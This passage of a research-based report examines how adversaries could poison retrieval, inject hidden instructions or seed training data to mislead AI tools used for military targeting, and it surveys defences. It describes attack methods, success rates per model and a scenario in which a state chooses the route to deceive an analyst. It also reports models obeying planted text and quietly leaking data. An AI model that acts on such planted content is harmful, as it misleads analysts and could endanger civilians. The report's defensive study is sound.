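| Wholesaler's delivery times | (0.0, 0.5, 0.9) | 0.20 |

If the software fetches two passages, the model reads the forged post and the intercept. The delivery times are the best evidence that the building is civilian, but the software leaves them out because they are about groceries and the question is about a brigade. If the analyst then asked what the warehouse was used for, the question's vector might be (0.1, 0.6, 0.7). The delivery times would score 0.93 and the forged post 0.52.

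Nothing in this calculation measures truth. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, describe the result as a gap between relevance and reliability. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for giving a model fetched documents to write from.)

### Getting a falsehood fetched and accepted

A planted falsehood works only if the software fetches it and the model repeats its claim. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack designed to meet both conditions. The researchers used three public collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts, and 100 questions from each with short factual answers. For every question, GPT-4 made up a wrong answer, and the researchers added five false texts supporting it to the collection. Their simulated attacker could not see the collection or query the model that would read it.

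Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections when the planted texts were present. Without those texts, it answered 70 to 83% of the questions correctly. Across all eight models tested, the rate of chosen wrong answers was between 88% and 99%.

Further experiments on the first collection examined the two tests separately. Texts that matched the question but offered no answer always reached the model, but the model gave the attacker's answer to only 3% of questions. When the researchers used false stories that were not tailored to the question, only about half reached the model, and the attack succeeded on 69% of questions.

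These models are now old, and the design favoured the attacker. The software fetched five texts per question, and nearly all of them were planted, so the model saw almost no true evidence. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the method works only when the fetched texts include more planted ones than correct ones. Five forged posts might therefore be enough to mislead a model about a warehouse that few genuine pages mention.

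*ToxicRAG* (2026) describes a later attack that reduces the number of planted documents further, to one per question, and presents the false answer as a recent change. It was tested only on four small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, in a simple question-answering set-up. The approach would suit military subjects, though, because units move. A false report that the brigade has left its old command post does not conflict with older documents that place it there.

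### How current models handle conflicting sources

A stronger test is whether a model accepts a falsehood when it can easily find the truth. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models could not know the answers from training. They placed one false article at the top of the search results. The models could search and read for up to 100 rounds, and several independent articles supported the truth.

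OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 65.1% of questions correctly without the false article and 18.2% with it. The older o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 averaged about the same number of searches and page visits in both conditions (6.5 and 6.6), so the contradiction did not lead it to look further. The models also stayed confident when they were wrong. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

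The researchers put the article in first place themselves, so the experiment did not test how hard it would be to get it there. They also used models that their makers have since replaced, and gave them no special instructions about checking sources. Still, the experiment shows that access to true documents offers little protection if the model stops reading too soon.

The best evidence on newer models comes from a study of shopping advice. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) let ten models search 72,039 genuine web pages mixed with 770 planted pages that promoted invented brands. They tested three versions of the planted pages. The first only asserted the claim, the second worked it into an ordinary-looking guide or review, and the third added false support such as ratings, certificates and reports. The table gives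 the share of cases in which a model recommended a fake brand after coming across it.

| Model | Bare assertion | Guide or review | False support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% |

The count includes weak recommendations such as "worth considering", and an assistant may be more careful about a military target than about a fitness band. But the models did very little checking, and they looked for and found independent evidence about the brand in only about 2% of cases. A warning about fake evidence made Claude more careful but barely changed GPT-5.6's results.

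Two models also did worse when they received the top-ranked pages all at once than when they ran their own searches. A basic document store for analysts also delivers the top-ranked pages all at once.

This has happened on the real web. Bi and colleagues describe a televised consumer investigation in March 2026 that invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and seeded the web with fake reviews and rankings. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. No genuine page said that Apollo-9 did not exist, just as no page in the warehouse case says that the brigade is not in the warehouse.

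Models differ widely in how easily planted documents mislead them. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes a test in which three false sources recommended an invented add-on for AI software. GPT-5.5 accepted it in 16 of 18 cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Claude resisted partly because it was unfamiliar with the software. For one product, it gave no useful answer in any of ten cases even without planted pages, and in eight of them it denied that the product or its add-ons existed. A model that rejects whatever is new to it would be hard to fool but of little use to an analyst, who mostly asks about recent events. Claude accepted genuine products in a few checks on other software, so a model can be both cautious and useful.

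*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that when sources disagreed, models tended to favour the more credible one. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse that preference, and instructions to the model did not reliably prevent this. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of this reversal in 13 open-weight models, and a separate finding that reworded copies of one argument can outweigh independent support. Intelligence analysts call this problem circular reporting, in which one claim arrives through several channels and seems to confirm itself. Software can delete exact copies fairly easily but may not recognise rewritten versions of the same rumour.

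A planted document can mislead a model without being false. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law or technical advice had been reversed, and gave models genuine documents from before the change. A single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had given correctly without it. In a separate test, the researchers gave four open models the same old document and dated the question either before or after the change. The dates alone had little effect on the answers, but when the researchers stated exactly when the guidance had stopped applying, the two larger models switched to the right answer almost every time.

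State B could use this weakness without writing anything new. If the army rented the warehouse for storage twelve years ago, B's officers could repost a newspaper article about the rental, and a fact-checker would find that the article was real.

### Commands and data in one stream

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A well-built database program receives the command through one channel and a customer's name through another, so it doesn't run a name that looks like a command. A language model receives both instructions and data through the same channel, a weakness that Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) call "context flattening" in *Silent Egress*. Only a learned preference for the operator's instructions keeps the model from treating text on a stranger's web page the same way.

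A model may follow instructions planted in the documents it reads. *Not What You've Signed Up For*, a 2023 paper by Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, described this attack and called it indirect prompt injection, now the standard term. Deleting every command from the documents would be impractical because intelligence material is full of them. An analyst who asks for a summary of an intercepted order to move to the quarry by dawn needs the model to report the order without treating it as an instruction to itself.

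A model can follow a planted instruction and still give an answer that looks normal. Lan and colleagues ran 480 trials with a 7-billion-parameter model that could contact outside websites. Hidden text in a page made the model send out confidential data about 89% of the time, and checks of the final answer missed 95% of those leaks. The model was easy to attack because it was small and had minimal instructions, and the data was in plain view. A closed military network would block the outgoing message, but it would not stop an instruction that only changed the model's summary.

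### How often current models obey

Large commercial models are much harder to hijack. Gray Swan, a security firm, developed the main current benchmark with Anthropic and government institutes in Britain and the United States. It contains 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios that involve writing code, using software tools or operating a screen, according to TechFeed, a technology news service. Single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the benchmark. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, instructions hidden in content succeeded 2.94 to 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

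Repeated attempts raise these rates. The table also includes figures for older models, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and from VentureBeat, a technology news site. The tests differ, so the rows do not form a single ranking.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
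| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, current Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, current Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's tests | 3.77% | not reported |

If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Opus 4.5, this formula gives 38% after 10 attempts, which is close to the measured figure, but 99% after 100, when the measured figure was 63%. In some scenarios, evidently, nearly every attack failed. An adversary can therefore raise the chance of success by planting many different pages, though by less than the formula suggests, and a page has no effect unless the system fetches it.

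The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8, which scored 0.5% on the Gray Swan benchmark, was hijacked in about 31% of tests as a browser agent before safeguards took effect. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no hijackings of Opus 5 in the same role across 129 scenarios.

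Other companies' models have done worse in some tests. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a page of published results for the LivePI benchmark, lists 10.7% for Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (higher scores are worse). The American military portal GenAI.mil opened with a Gemini model, so the choice of supplier may affect how exposed its users are.

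Google does not expect a permanent fix. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that this is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Most of the tests also concern agents that can take actions, such as running a command or sending a file. They provide less evidence on whether a hidden line can make a model drop one fact from a summary, which would be enough to mislead an analyst.

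### A summariser for security logs

The closest published parallel to an analyst's tool comes from computer security, where staff use language models to summarise records of activity on their networks. Intruders write part of those records because their visits leave entries, much as an enemy writes part of what an intelligence service collects. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* describes a test in which researchers hid an instruction in a log entry and asked a model to summarise suspicious activity. In the reported examples where this worked, the summary included an instruction for staff to contact the attacker's email address.

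The researchers ran five open models 2,250 times under nine conditions. The attack succeeded in 362 runs (16.1%), but the success rate varied widely between conditions.

| Log entries in the store | One planted entry | One planted entry disguised as a security event | Several planted entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.4% | 55.6% | 13.6% |
| 50 | 0% | 0% (never fetched) | 14.0% |
| 100 | 0% (never fetched) | 0% | 1.2% |

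Two of the zeros don't measure the models' resistance, because the software never fetched the planted entry. In the other two, it fetched the entry every time and the models still did not comply, perhaps because the surrounding material diluted its effect. The small store was by far the most vulnerable. An analyst who asks about one building in a small town may be similarly vulnerable, since only a few passages will match.

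In the smallest store, several planted entries repeating a command succeeded less than a quarter as often as a single entry. The researchers suspect that the models treated the repeated commands as noise. Repeating a falsehood, by contrast, helps the attacker because the repetition looks like corroboration.

The figures do not carry over directly to the models in Maven. The five models tested were small open-weight models, and average success rates ranged from 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The operator's instructions contained no warning about commands in the logs, every run used the same question, and fixed rules graded the answers. The results are more relevant to a unit that runs a small open-weight model on its own computers, for secrecy or because its connection is poor.

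### Planted instructions on the live web

Google searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds copies of two to three billion web pages a month. It first searched for typical phrases, then used Gemini to assess whether the text seemed out of place, and finally had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about this kind of attack.

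Many of the real examples were pranks, such as hidden text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted assistants to recommend their business or avoid their site. A small number of examples were attempts to steal data or delete files, but these were crude and seemed to be experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive leaves out most social media, so the search missed one of the places an intelligence service would be most likely to look for eyewitnesses.

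Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares these results with those of the security firm Forcepoint. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains, which suggests some people are using shared tools. *Fooling AI Agents*, a separate report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes planted instructions found on real websites. None of this shows an attack on a military system, but it does show that text written to command a model is already on the pages that open-source collection copies.

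### Which route would State B choose?

The three routes make different demands on B's officers and leave different evidence behind.

| | Planted falsehood | Planted instruction | Training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A few convincing pages and the accounts to post them | One line of text, but perhaps many attempts | Hundreds of documents for a simple backdoor, probably far more for anything subtle |
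| Speed | Works once A's software has copied the page | Works once A's software has copied the page | Works only after a company trains and releases a new model |
| Precision | Can name one building, if the analyst asks a matching question | Can dictate the answer, if the model obeys | Poor for a target chosen late |
| What a reviewer sees | Documents that support the answer | A cited page that does not support the answer, or a missing fact | Nothing wrong in any document |

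Poisoning training data takes too long to use for a building chosen in the week of a strike. Planting an instruction, such as the hidden line in the page about road closures, takes little time or money. But the instruction would probably fail against a model like Opus 5, and it would alert any of A's staff who found it.

A planted instruction that worked could also expose B. If the model named the warehouse as brigade headquarters and cited the page about road closures, an analyst who opened that page would find nothing about a headquarters. An instruction to leave out the grocery business would be safer for B, because the analyst would have no citation to check for a fact the model omitted.

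Planted falsehoods are B's best choice on the present evidence. They work on models that ignore hidden commands, they can be ready within days, and several versions of the story make it more convincing. Their main disadvantage is that anyone can read them. The wholesaler might notice the new label on the public map and complain, or a reporter might visit the building. A's analyst might also ask the second question, about what the warehouse is for, and receive the delivery times. But an analyst who opens only the sources cited for the first answer will find that they support the summary, because several residents, a map and a local newspaper all place the brigade in the warehouse.

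## Are states already planting material for models, and does it work?

Operators linked to Russia publish millions of articles a year on websites that almost nobody reads, and chatbots sometimes repeat the claims in them. How often they do depends mainly on the question. One study found false claims in 5% of answers. Another, which used questions about subjects with little mainstream coverage, found contested or false claims in about 70%. There appears to be no public case of such material changing a decision about what to attack, but any such case would probably be kept secret.

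### The Pravda network

The best-studied campaign is the Pravda network, a group of websites that Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified in February 2024. Viginum traced the network's administration to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The sites only republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, much of it machine-translated, on about 150 domains. About 40 of the sites are in Russian and named after places in Ukraine, such as Kherson-News.ru, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Software that collects local news from a war zone could easily pick up a site with a name like that.

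The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network publishes 20,273 articles every 48 hours:

20,273 / 2 × 365 ≈ 3.7 million articles a year

The non-profit thinks the true figure is higher, because its sample left out some of the busiest sites. Few people read the network's content. NewsGuard cites estimates of 955 visitors a month for Pravda-en.com, compared with 14.4 million visits for RT.com, the Russian state broadcaster's site. The network's 67 Telegram channels average 43 followers.

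### Who the articles are for

Nobody has published an order or contract that states the network's purpose, so researchers have to infer it. The American Sunlight Project (2025), in *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops*, concluded that the network "appears to be set up" to flood language models. It found poor formatting and no search function, which suggests the pages weren't designed for human readers. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), notes that the main site gives web crawlers a directory of its pages, which lets them copy the whole site quickly.

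Someone close to the campaign has also stated an intent to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow, told Russian officials at a conference in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The Pravda sites carry claims that Dougan has promoted, but NewsGuard does not show that he runs them.

Other explanations fit most of these clues. Ordinary news sites also give crawlers a directory, to help search engines find their articles. NewsGuard dates the network's launch to April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) traces its activity back to 2014. Its operators may have started targeting chatbots later, or they may simply want impressive totals to show their superiors. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et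 al., 2025) points out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to shape language models, which is a reasonable judgement of how the network operates today. The motive matters less to an intelligence service than to a diplomat, because a page written to rank highly in search results can mislead a model just as well as one written for the model.

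### How often chatbots repeat the claims

NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to every chatbot as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% debunked it, and the rest did neither.

The headline figure is a poor measure of how chatbots answer neutral questions. Requests for misinformation made up a third of the test, so a set of chatbots that obeyed all of them and answered everything else correctly would have scored 33%. The actual results were more mixed. When NewsGuard asked whether fighters from Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, four of the ten chatbots said yes. Six accepted the premise of "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", although Ukraine had not banned Trump's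 social network.

NewsGuard also cannot trace most of the false answers to the Pravda network. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers, false or not, linked to a Pravda article that spread one, so at least 95 false answers had no such link. Some chatbots do not cite sources, and others may have found the same stories in the Russian media that Pravda copies.

Alyukov and colleagues ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern, asking each question four times in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Another count found that 34 answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four of those 34 used the citation to support a falsehood. Gemini gave about two thirds of the false answers, whereas nearly all the Pravda links came from Copilot.

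The links appeared only in answers to obscure questions. Each question produced 32 answers, which gives the following rates.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Three well-known claims that reputable media had debunked | 96 | 0 |
| Five questions taken from NewsGuard | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Five questions about details in Pravda stories | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. A chatbot that searches for such a subject uses whatever it finds. They argue that if Russia had successfully "groomed" the models, Pravda links would have turned up in answers to all types of question.

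That argument is weaker than it looks. A link comes from a web search, so it is little evidence of what the model learned in training. Planted training text would also affect answers on obscure subjects most. And someone has to publish the false article that fills a void. The study does show that people who ask ordinary questions about the news rarely receive the network's claims, but intelligence analysts spend much of their time on questions that no newspaper has covered.

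Voids can also close. In November 2025, a writer at UTS (2025), an Australian university, asked ChatGPT and Copilot the Azov and Truth Social questions again. Both rejected the claims and linked to fact-checkers. This was an informal, two-question test, but it suggests that published corrections help. But in the warehouse case, State B would need its story to last only a few days, and fact-checkers may take longer than that to notice a claim about a grocery wholesaler.

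### Later tests and other sources

Newer studies have looked beyond Pravda. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Russian state media or sites tied to the Russian state appeared in 18% of answers, but only two links in the study led to Pravda sites. Russian state-linked sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to biased questions, and 24% of answers to requests for evidence supporting a fixed pro-Russian view. An analyst who asks for evidence that the brigade is in the warehouse is also asking for support for a fixed view, and would do better to ask where the brigade is.

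The British think tank Demos tested models on 50 claims from a different Russian front, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, according to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries, founded the foundation, a sham human rights group. Demos collected about 3,000 answers from five models, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. In 16.6% of answers, the model endorsed the group's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, cited the group as evidence that Ukraine was sending processed human meat to frontline warehouses.

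OpenAI replied that it had retired that model, which had been available only to developers. The French company Mistral, whose model had also repeated a claim, said Demos had tested its raw model, not its finished product, which has extra checks. A military contractor that builds its own intelligence application starts from a model supplied to developers, so it may have to add checks that a consumer chatbot already has.

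The highest rates come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a study commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index. It tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because mainstream outlets hardly covered them. Claude repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral in 71%. These rates don't estimate everyday performance, because the researchers deliberately looked for weak spots. But an adversary would look for such subjects too, and newer models are evidently still vulnerable on them.

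The studies measure different things, so the rows below do not rank the chatbots or show a trend.

| Study | Subject of the questions | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, one wording meant to produce misinformation | 450 | 33.55% repeated a claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions on well-known and obscure claims | 416 | 5% supported a claim |
| Maristany de las Casas | The war in Ukraine in general | 300 | 18% cited a Russian state-linked source |
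| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | about 3,000 | 16.6% endorsed or legitimised a claim |
| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | 256 | about 70% repeated a contested or false claim |

Language can change the result as much as subject does. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's strategic communications centre in Riga, included Russian. It analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 election. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. The rate did not rise as the vote approached, which suggests that the way the assistants search mattered more than a campaign timed for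 the election.

A model adapted for the region is not necessarily safer. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) compared how open-weight models respond to Russian disinformation and found that the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted it least when questioned in Russian, while the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Analysts who study a Russian brigade will often search in Russian, the language in which planted articles are most plentiful.

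### From web archives into models

The chatbot tests mostly measure retrieval. DFRLab searched Common Crawl, which many developers use for training, to see whether the network's articles could also reach training data. Common Crawl contained 37 articles from Pravda in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later. Even if all 40,000 were in a single monthly crawl of about two billion pages, they would make up 0.002% of it.

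That is still 160 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor in their experiment. But those documents were all designed to teach one behaviour, whereas the Pravda articles cover many stories. Developers also filter the archive before they train on it. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for instance, describes removing Pravda domains from the model's training data.

DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has not been trained to act as an assistant, had memorized specific articles. It gave the model an article's opening sentence and checked whether the model could supply the rest. The model completed a January 2023 RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab could not run a useful test on Pravda because the network published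 most of its articles after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

Some accounts have blurred which material a model reproduced. *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing* (2026), a Breaking Defense opinion piece by the analyst Mark Ginsberg, lists Pravda, RT and Chinese material found in the archive, then says a major model reproduced "this content" nearly verbatim. The model reproduced the RT article and a press release from China's state broadcaster, not Pravda articles.

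Other campaigns in DFRLab's audit show that the success of planted material depends heavily on luck and web design. Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian campaign Doppelgänger, but the model could not complete any of the articles tested. Many pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms, load their text only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's software does not run scripts, so it archived those pages without their text. A model that cannot recite an article may still have learned from it. In the bushfire experiment by Tian and Rizoiu, a model retained the false story but not its exact figures.

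The strongest evidence that a government can influence models through training data comes from China's ordinary state press. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found text matching state-coordinated media in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of a widely used training collection. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 24%. After further training on 6,400 state-coordinated articles, a 13-billion-parameter model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80% of Chinese-language comparisons, where 50% would mean no change.

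Commercial models behave as this experiment would predict. Nine human raters compared answers to questions about China's leaders and institutions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answers to the Chinese-language questions more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. Messing, one of the researchers, later tested current models across 38 countries and found a correlation of −0.89 between a country's press freedom and how pro-government the answers were in its language, meaning that answers tended to be more pro-government where the press was less free. In *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, published by Good Authority, the research team acknowledges that no single part of the work proves the case, because companies do not disclose their training data.

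These findings are less alarming for military intelligence than they first appear, because they concern the tone of answers about governments and the effect comes from decades of state control over a national press. A hostile state could not easily use the same method to change a model's answers about one building.

### Data as a military target

Bresnick and Probasco argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy. When armed forces rely on software to interpret large amounts of information, their enemies have a reason to tamper with it. Bresnick and Probasco also warn of consequences for civilians who use the same data. A false label on a public map might send a missile or an ambulance to the wrong building.

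Adversaries were feeding false data to military computers before language models existed. During the Vietnam War, the US Air Force used computers to process signals from sensors in the jungles of Laos and find North Vietnamese supply lines. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes that system as "easily spoofed by the enemy on the ground". The North Vietnamese had to be near a sensor to fool it, whereas someone who posts a false report online can be in another country.

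*Anchoring Intelligence* (Krohley, 2025) warns that the American military's AI systems, including Maven, are only as good as their inputs. In August 2026, a US Special Operations leader warned that AI-enabled deception threatens future operations and makes a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). In October, Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, described how Russia floods chatbots with fake articles (Mukhina, 2026, *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare*). *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Lieber Institute, 2025) proposes that the United States covertly poison its rivals' data.

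None of this is evidence that a state is planting tactical facts, such as the location of a headquarters, for a model to find. NewsGuard's published examples are mostly political, such as the claim about Truth Social. One claimed that Trump had ordered an American military facility in Greece closed, but it would not have helped anyone find a target. Wikipedia has more military material. DFRLab found 1,907 links to Pravda sites on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. Almost four fifths of the links were on the Russian and Ukrainian editions, and many of the pages cover military units, weapons, losses or the course of the war. Wikipedia contributors added the links, possibly in good faith. Models could draw on those pages through both retrieval and future training.

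A state can also mislead a model with statements that are defensible from its own point of view. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, notes that Russian outlets emphasise who holds territory in practice, while Ukrainian outlets emphasise who holds it under international law. When a system retrieves state media aimed at foreign readers, its answers differ more from one language to another. An analyst who asks which country a town belongs to could get either answer, and would need to know whether the source meant control in practice or under international law.

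Some campaigns target the people who check claims. Alyukov and colleagues mention Operation Overload, which flooded analysts with requests to debunk false stories. Such a campaign can work without fooling anyone, because an analyst who is busy with one forgery has less time for the next.

Governments also create data voids without planting anything. Ginsberg describes how Iran shut down its internet in January 2026, Israel restricts reporters' access to Gaza, and Gulf states control coverage of Iranian missile strikes on their territory. The US government has pressed satellite companies to limit the images they publish, and several have agreed. Such restrictions can protect troops, but they also remove some of the genuine material that would contradict a forgery.

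### The public record of military cases

The known military record contains warnings and experiments, but apparently no case of planted content changing a targeting decision made with a language model. Ginsberg writes that it is unclear whether the Pentagon has encountered the problem in its own systems. The closest public example is the American strike on the school in Minab, where an out-of-date record, rather than planted content, apparently led to the wrong target.

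The absence of reported cases is weak evidence because outsiders cannot examine the systems. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) says that armed forces deploy AI targeting tools without transparent testing, and that the United States credits them with about 1,000 targets a day in Iran. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the information behind it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If nobody authenticated a document before a strike, investigators may struggle to recognise it as a forgery afterwards. The side that planted it has every reason to keep quiet, and embarrassment may stop the side that believed it from disclosing the mistake.

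A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose a successful deception becomes public only if the attacking force learns that the target was wrong, investigates, traces the error to a planted page and publishes what it found. If each step has an even chance of following from the one before, the chance of a public report is:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.06, or 6%

These odds are invented, but they are not obviously too low. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that one such deception had happened should, after hearing of none, still put the chance at about 19%:

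(0.20 × 0.94) / (0.20 × 0.94 + 0.80) ≈ 0.19

The lack of publicly known cases is stronger evidence against such deceptions being common than against a single one having occurred. If each case had a 6% chance of coming to light, the chance that 50 separate cases all stayed hidden would be about 0.94⁵⁰, or roughly 5%. But this assumes that the cases would come to light independently, and a single decision to classify the investigations could hide all 50.

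## Can manipulation be prevented or caught before a strike?

Existing defences remove much of the crude material that adversaries plant, and one design blocks nearly all hidden commands in a standard test. But no technical defence establishes whether a supposed eyewitness exists. A well-written forgery can pass every automatic check, so someone has to find out where the story came from to catch it before a strike.

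### Filtering the training data

Companies filter web text before they train language models on it. Simple rules discard pages that are very short, repetitive or full of symbols, and other programs then check the language and quality of the rest. Graf and colleagues followed pages with planted comments through one such set of filters. The rules let through 28.8% of the pages, the language check 40.4% of those, and the quality check 47.1% of the remainder, so 5.5% passed all three. The same kind of page with its original comments passed only 7.2% of the time, so most of the pages were removed for reasons unrelated to the poison.

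Some developers also use a model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish and repeated commands but, as expected, kept about two thirds of the planted false claims, since rewriting is meant to change a page's wording and keep its claims.

Filtering works best when developers know in advance which subject they want to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models trained without texts on areas of biology that have dangerous uses. These models did as well as others on general tests, and they resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. A company could remove known propaganda sites in the same way, but it would have no reason to look for false claims about one grocery wholesaler.

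Developers who don't know what to look for have to search for statistical oddities. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 100 were poisoned. The researchers threw out the half that the model predicted worst, on the theory that poison is harder to learn. That removed 48 of the 100 poisoned examples and left 52 among the remaining 5,000:

52 / 5,000 = 1.04%

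The filter discarded half the data without lowering the poisoned share, which had started at 1%. This poison taught the model to refuse requests, which models learn easily, so the filter may work better against other kinds of poison.

Developers can also check provenance. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for an Israeli security institute, recommends recording it for every item. This record helps investigators trace a fault, but large collections require specialised systems and a lot of storage to maintain it. Digital signatures can prove that nobody has altered a file since its author signed it. However, State B's officers could sign their own forgeries, because a signature doesn't show whether the author is honest.

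Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where strangers can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot text added later. They haven't tested either idea. Both target comments on other people's websites, and neither would catch a sham news site that publishes its own articles.

### Testing a finished model for backdoors

A backdoor that gets past the filters may still leave traces in the finished model. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that exploits one of them, which is that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

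1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different settings. Many of them reproduce training examples.
2. It searches the outputs for pieces of text that keep recurring, since the trigger is likely to be one of them.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
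4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

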